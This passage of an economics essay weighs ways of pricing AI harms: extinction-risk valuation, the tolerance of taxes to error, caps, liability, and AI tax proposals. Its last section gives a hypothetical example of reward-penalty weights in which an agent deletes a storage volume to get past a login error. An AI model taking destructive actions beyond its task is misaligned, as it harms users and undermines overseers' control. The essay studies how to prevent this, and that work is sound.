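The argument is strong for sums of that size, but it depends on the risk being at least that large and on the money helping. Someone who sincerely believes the odds are 1 in 30 million would reject the first assumption. On the second, a commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) points out that many people in AI safety accuse one another of increasing the danger, and fears that spending $100 billion a year could do net harm. If it did, a higher price on extinction would not justify spending more.

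A range of estimates also isn't enough to set a tax. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI, but the right rate would depend on how much risk each additional chip adds, which none of these estimates measures.

A government could instead set a safety limit and ban AI development that exceeds it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner acting for all of humanity might prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work if the risk of extinction can't be cut to zero. The result reverses only if extra wealth can raise well-being without limit.

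Setting a limit on risk removes the need for a price, but somebody still has to choose an acceptable risk. In Jones's August 2025 slides, the risk worth taking for 10% annual growth ranges from 33% to 2% or less, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If AI would also halve death rates from other causes, even cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, since they care about their total risk of dying. Whoever enforces the limit must also judge whether a new system exceeds it, which raises the same disagreement over whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%.

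A complete halt avoids that judgement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one, and acknowledges that it would need coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. If one country did not halt, people everywhere would still face the risk.

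## How accurate must a price be for a market mechanism to help?

Economists often frame the dispute over surveys as a choice between some number and no number. In *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, Diamond and Hausman (1994) preferred no number. They thought surveys failed consistency tests because people had no real preferences about the goods being valued, so better questionnaires were unlikely to help. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), Hausman recalls that Diamond already considered the method hopeless in 1994, while he himself was only dubious. By 2012 he agreed with Diamond, and wrote that respondents are often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly".

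Timothy Haab, John Whitehead and two colleagues replied in 2013 that Hausman had reviewed the evidence selectively and had no good reason to dismiss contingent valuation. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative when Prices Aren't Available*, notes that students have also failed an adding-up test with coffee and pizza. If such inconsistency proves that people have no preferences about rivers, it also proves that they have none about these everyday purchases.

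Carson says that leaving a harm out of the calculation values it at zero, while banning the activity treats the harm as limitless. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Hausman and two colleagues estimated the loss from missed recreation trips at $4 million. Alaska's survey, which included passive-use value, put the loss at $2.8 billion.

Hausman wants surveys to have "zero weight in public decision-making", but he doesn't accept that the harm would then be valued at zero. He expects experts, trustees and politicians to judge it in other ways. He and Diamond argued in 1994 that Congress decides with or without a survey. If so, a survey figure has to be more accurate than the one officials would otherwise have in mind. Nobody has measured how accurate the officials' figure is, but we can work out how wrong a price can be before it does more damage than having no price.

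### The cost of a wrong tax

Suppose AI agents do office tasks that cause an average of $10 of harm each to outsiders, such as strangers whose meetings the agents cancel. Users currently buy every task that is worth at least its price to them. The least valuable task is worth almost nothing beyond its price, the next is worth one cent more than its price, the next two cents more, and so on. A $10 tax per task would therefore stop 1,000 tasks, worth an average of $5 each to users beyond their price. The tax payments only move money from users to the government, so they don't count as a loss.

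| Tax per task | Tasks stopped | Benefit users lose | Harm avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 500 | $1,250 | $5,000 | $3,750 |
| $10 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $15 | 1,500 | $11,250 | $15,000 | $3,750 |
| $20 | 2,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $25 | 2,500 | $31,250 | $25,000 | −$6,250 |

The right tax gains $5,000. A tax that is 50% too high or too low still gains 75% of that, and a tax is worse than no tax only if it exceeds $20.

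The same holds for any harm *h* per unit, provided demand is a straight line. Let *b* be the amount by which the value of a task falls from one task to the next, here one cent. A tax *t* stops *t*/*b* tasks, worth *t*/2 each on average, so:

net gain = *ht*/*b* − *t*²/2*b*

The gain is largest when *t* equals *h*, where it is *h*²/2*b*. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the loss from a wrong tax:

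loss from a tax of *t* = (*t* − *h*)²/2*b*

loss from no tax = *h*²/2*b*

Any tax between zero and 2*h* is therefore better than no tax. The slope *b* affects both losses equally, so the tax authority can make this comparison without knowing *b*, but it needs *b* to judge whether the gain would cover the cost of running the tax.

The two estimates of air pollution from data centres were $18 and $38 per megawatt-hour. If the true harm is $38, a tax of $18 removes 72% of the loss. If the true harm is $18, a tax of $38 is slightly worse than none, because it is more than double the right rate. A tax of $28 removes 69% of the loss if the true harm is $18 and 93% if it is $38. A tax set between the two estimates is therefore worth having even when we don't know which is right.

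Hypothetical bias is usually small enough to fit within this margin. Murphy and colleagues found that people overstated their values by a median factor of 1.35, at which a tax based on a survey would remove 88% of the loss. At their mean factor of 2.60, the loss would be more than two and a half times as large as with no tax. But in this model a tax that is too low is never worse than no tax, so the tax authority can guard against overstatement by setting the tax below the survey figure. If it used half the survey figure, the tax would do net damage only if people overstated their values more than fourfold.

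The same asymmetry applies to the choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. Suppose people would want 2.6 times as much to accept a harm as they would pay to avoid it, which is the median ratio in Horowitz and McConnell's review. A tax based on what people would pay still removes 62% of the loss if compensation is the right measure, but a tax based on compensation is worse than no tax if payment is the right measure. The lower figure is therefore the safer one to start with, though that doesn't make it fair to victims who have a right to be free of the harm.

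Insensitivity to scope can cause much larger errors. In the Atlanta bird survey, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. The first answer implies a rate per bird about 90 times as high as the second. No plausible rounding down would protect a tax from an error of that size, so Hausman has good reason to consider scope and embedding the hardest problems to solve.

In the 1996 review that Carson and Groves cite, survey values averaged 0.89 times those inferred from people's behaviour, which is well inside the range where a tax helps. But Carson concedes that the published ratios cluster near one or at very high values, which suggests that researchers and journals favour results that support one side.

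### When the margin is smaller

The $10 tax is right if the cancelled meetings are the only effect on outsiders. If each task also gives outsiders $6 of benefit, because the people at the other end get a quicker reply, the net harm is $4 and the $10 tax is two and a half times the right amount. In general, if an activity has a harm of *h* and an unpriced benefit of *g* per unit, the right tax is *h* − *g*, and taxing it at *h* beats no tax only if *g* is less than half of *h*.

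Most of the gains that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured don't belong in *g*, because they go to users, who already consider them when deciding whether to buy. Benefits to others, such as a cheaper medicine that AI helped discover, do belong. A seller's profit margin has a similar effect. If a company with few rivals charges $6 more than a task costs it, users already skip the tasks worth less than $6 to them, and adding a $10 tax would stop too many.

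A tax based only on the effects an agency can measure may do damage if the effects it leaves out are mostly benefits. If they are mostly further harms, the tax is too low but still helps.

Some activity will also move. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on data centres could send computing to another state or country. If the harm is global, as with carbon dioxide, moving the activity achieves nothing. If 30% of the activity that leaves reappears elsewhere, each unit that leaves avoids only 70% of the harm on average, and the right tax is 0.7*h*. If more than half reappears, taxing at the full *h* is worse than doing nothing. A local harm such as noise leaves the region that taxes it but may disturb people elsewhere.

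These errors multiply. If a survey overstates the harm by 35% and 30% of the activity moves abroad, the tax is 1.35 ÷ 0.7 = 1.93 times the right rate. The tax then removes only 14% of the loss, although neither error would have been serious alone.

### Harms that rise steeply

The $10 harm was the same for every task, but some harms are slight up to a point and then grow quickly. Suppose data centres take 100 megalitres of water a day from a river. The first 90 megalitres do no damage, the 91st does $100 of damage, the 92nd does $200, and so on up to $1,000 for the 100th. The operators can use recycled water instead, which costs them $20 for the first megalitre they replace, $40 for the second, and so on.

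If a study correctly measured the damage from the last megalitre, a tax based on it would be $1,000 per megalitre. The operators would then replace 50 megalitres a day at a cost of $25,000, to prevent damage worth $5,000. The best tax is about $167, which would lead them to replace 8.3 megalitres at a cost of about $700 and prevent damage worth about $4,900. Taxing at today's measured damage is worse than no tax whenever the damage per unit rises faster with use than the cost per unit of cutting back rises with each cut. The tax authority therefore needs to know how the damage changes as use falls, which it can't learn from a survey about a single level of harm.

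The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with fixed limits in 1974, for the case where the regulator doesn't know what it will cost firms to cut back. Suppose recycled water turns out to cost $100 more per megalitre than the region expected. Operators who face the $167 tax will replace only 3.3 megalitres, and too much damage continues. Compared with the best response to the new cost, the region loses about $1,040 a day. If it had instead capped use at 91.7 megalitres, the operators would replace slightly too much water, and the loss would be about $42. With straight lines, the two losses follow a simple rule:

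loss from the tax ÷ loss from the cap = (slope of damage ÷ slope of cost)²

Here the slopes are $100 and $20, so the tax loses 25 times as much as the cap. If the slopes were reversed, the cap would lose 25 times as much as the tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) explain in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that when the cost of cutting back is fairly flat, a small error in the price causes a large error in the quantity.

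By this rule, a tax suits carbon dioxide from data centres, since one more ton does about as much damage as the last. A cap suits water from a river in drought, or electricity on a grid close to a blackout. For catastrophe, the choice depends on how the risk grows, which nobody knows. A tax on AI chips, which Jones has suggested, would suit a risk that grows a little with each chip. If the danger jumps once systems pass some level of ability, a limit below that level would be much safer.

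### What the proposed AI taxes would price

No tax authority can observe an AI harm directly, so it has to tax something that it can count. Faivre and Cen compare several possibilities:

| What the government taxes | What it covers | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) or paid requests to a model | Use of AI services bought from another company | Training, and firms that run their own models |
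| Purchases of data-centre computing | Both training and use | Firms that build their own data centres |
| Electricity and water used by data centres | All computing, including in-house | Differences in harm between places |
| Profits above a normal level | Gains of the largest developers | Any link to one more unit of harm |

They report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

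A uniform tax rate can help overall while doing damage in some places. Suppose a unit of cooling water does $18 of harm in a dry region and $2 in a wet one, and demand is the same in both. A $10 tax removes 80% of the loss in the dry region but makes the loss in the wet region 16 times as large. The combined loss still falls by 61%. Water meters already record where water is used, so a government could avoid the damage by setting a separate rate for each region.

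Worse problems arise when firms can reduce the taxed quantity without reducing the harm, and even a perfect estimate of the harm would not fix them. An AI agent that asks before deleting a file uses more tokens than one that goes ahead, so a tax on tokens makes caution more expensive. Faivre and Cen give another example, a tax credit for AI developers that compensate the people whose work they train on. A credit based on the total paid gives developers a reason to sign a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of people paid gives them a reason to make many tiny payments.

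Faivre and Cen also want AI taxes to pay for oversight and to compensate people who bear AI's costs. A tax with those aims doesn't need a price for the harm, but it still changes what firms do. If the government charges $50 per megawatt-hour to raise money when the harm is $18, the tax does the same damage as a $50 tax based on a bad survey.

### A tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, derive a tax rate without any survey. In their model, the right tax on each automated job equals the sales that rival firms lose because the displaced worker spends less:

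tax = wage × share of lost income not replaced × share of income spent in the sector × (1 − 1/number of firms)

Take a wage of $50,000 and a sector of seven firms. If displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income and workers spend half their income in the sector, the tax is $50,000 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 6/7 = $15,000 a year for each job.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that the loss grows with the square of the error, so even an imprecise tax brings a gain. This holds as long as the tax is less than double the right rate. If displaced workers turned out to recover more than 65% of their income, the right tax would be under $7,500, and the $15,000 tax would be worse than none. If they moved to better-paid work, the right tax would be negative, which is a subsidy for automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, since workers who lost their jobs in the past usually had large and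 lasting cuts in earnings.

A larger doubt is whether the model counts losses correctly. In its basic version, when spending falls, the price drops but firms produce as much as before. Buyers then get the same goods for less money, but the model adds up wages and profits in money terms and leaves out that saving. The saving is an unpriced benefit, like the quicker replies above. If it exceeds half of what rival firms lose, the full tax would do net damage.

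### When developers and regulators disagree

Guerreiro and colleagues study a developer who is more optimistic about a product's risks than the regulator. Suppose the developer puts the chance of $10 billion in harm at 1% and the regulator puts it at 10%. If the government made the developer pay for any harm, the developer would expect to pay $100 million, while the regulator would expect $1 billion in harm. If the product is worth $500 million, the developer will release it even though the regulator would prefer it didn't. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's 2023 version of the paper adds that developers also ignore any damage beyond the most they can be made to pay.

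Alternatively, the government could charge the regulator's estimate, $1 billion, before release. This would stop the release, but the developer could still test the product on a limited number of users, and would test it on too many because it expects good results. To correct for that, the regulator would have to know what the developer really believes. If the tax depended on what the developer said it believed, the developer would pretend to be more worried than it was in order to pay less.

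Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage approval process. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or to require a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, it approves the product or withdraws it. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of such a trial. In the paper's model, the two-stage process achieves the best possible outcome without anyone needing to know the developer's beliefs.

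They judge taxes against that ideal, which is a higher standard than being better than no tax. In their model, a bill for actual harm would still help, because it would stop only releases that the more pessimistic regulator would also have stopped. The approval process works only if the harm shows up during the trial and the release is reversible. It also still requires a value for the harm, because to approve a product, the regulator must judge that its benefit to users exceeds the expected harm to everyone, and the model measures both in the same units. Two regulators who disagreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe could run the same trial and reach opposite decisions.

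### Mechanisms that avoid naming a price

Legislators can choose a cap for tradable permits without valuing the harm, and the permit price then has the same effect as a tax. Suppose a cap on data centres' electricity use leads to a permit price of $30 per megawatt-hour. If the harm is $18 per megawatt-hour, the cap removes 56% of the loss from leaving the harm unpriced. If a boom in AI pushes the permit price to $50, the cap becomes worse than having no cap. Legislators could prevent this by promising to sell extra permits at a fixed price, but they would need a rough value for the harm to choose that price.

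The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed another approach in 1971. The government picks an acceptable standard, then adjusts a charge until firms meet it. Suppose two companies' AI assistants each wrongly cancel 1,000 meetings a month, and a regulator wants to halve the total. One company can prevent each cancellation for $2 and the other for $8, but the regulator knows neither figure. It first charges $1 per cancellation, and neither company changes anything. It then raises the charge to $3, and the first company prevents all of its cancellations at a cost of $2,000 a month. Ordering each company to halve its own cancellations would have cost the two companies a total of $5,000 a month.

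With the charge, companies meet the standard at the lowest cost, but that doesn't show whether halving was the right goal. If the regulator learns what the second company's prevention would cost and still stops at halving, it has decided that a cancelled meeting does less than $8 of harm. Adjusting the charge by trial and error also takes time. A software company can respond within weeks, but a data centre can't move each time the charge changes.

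Under liability, no one has to predict the damage or imagine it in a survey, but the court still has to put a sum on lost sleep or lost privacy, or use one that a legislature has already chosen. Courts also miss many cases. If victims can trace only a quarter of the harm to its source, the company expects to pay a quarter of what it should, and liability removes only 44% of the loss. Multiplying each award by four would correct this, but the court would have to know that the share was a quarter. Liability weakens further when firms can't pay and insurers exclude AI from their policies.

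Hausman favours habitat equivalency analysis, in which trustees work out what it would cost to restore the environment. Carson objects that this has no direct link to what people lost. In an extreme case, he says, a company could destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and make up for it by restoring prairie in Nebraska. Someone has to judge how much prairie makes up for the lost wetlands, which means valuing them in acres instead of dollars.

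Repair works well for AI harms that can be fully repaired. PocketOS got its deleted database back, so nobody had to value the reservations in it. But someone still has to price the disruption, and no repair can make leaked medical records private again.

### Penalties for side effects in training

A developer who trains an AI agent to avoid side effects has to make a similar judgement. The usual approach subtracts a penalty from the agent's score:

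score = points for the task − *k* × change to the surroundings

The weight *k* is an exchange rate between finished work and harm. Suppose finishing a booking earns 10 points and unavoidably causes 3 units of change, such as new calendar entries. Partway through, the agent hits a login error. It can get around the error by deleting a storage volume, which adds 4 units of change, or ask the user for help, which loses one point for the delay.

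| What the agent does | Score | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the volume and finishes | 10 − 7*k* | 9.3 | 3 | −18 |
| Asks for help and finishes | 9 − 3*k* | 8.7 | 6 | −3 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent learns to delete the volume if the penalty weight is too low, and to do nothing if it is too high, because the penalty for even a successful booking then exceeds the reward. Any weight between 0.25 and 3 makes asking for help the best choice. The designer can therefore be wrong by a large factor and still get the right behaviour, because the agent is choosing between a few distinct actions. The range of weights that works for every task would be narrower if there were thousands of different tasks.

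No value of *k* can correct a poor measure of change. If a stray meeting invitation and a leaked contract each count as one unit, a *k* high enough to prevent the leak may also stop the agent from sending useful invitations. The designer has to decide how many stray invitations are as bad as one leaked contract. Users could help by saying which of two mistakes they would rather suffer, without naming sums of money. But a ranking of mistakes doesn't show how much finished work is worth giving up to prevent one.
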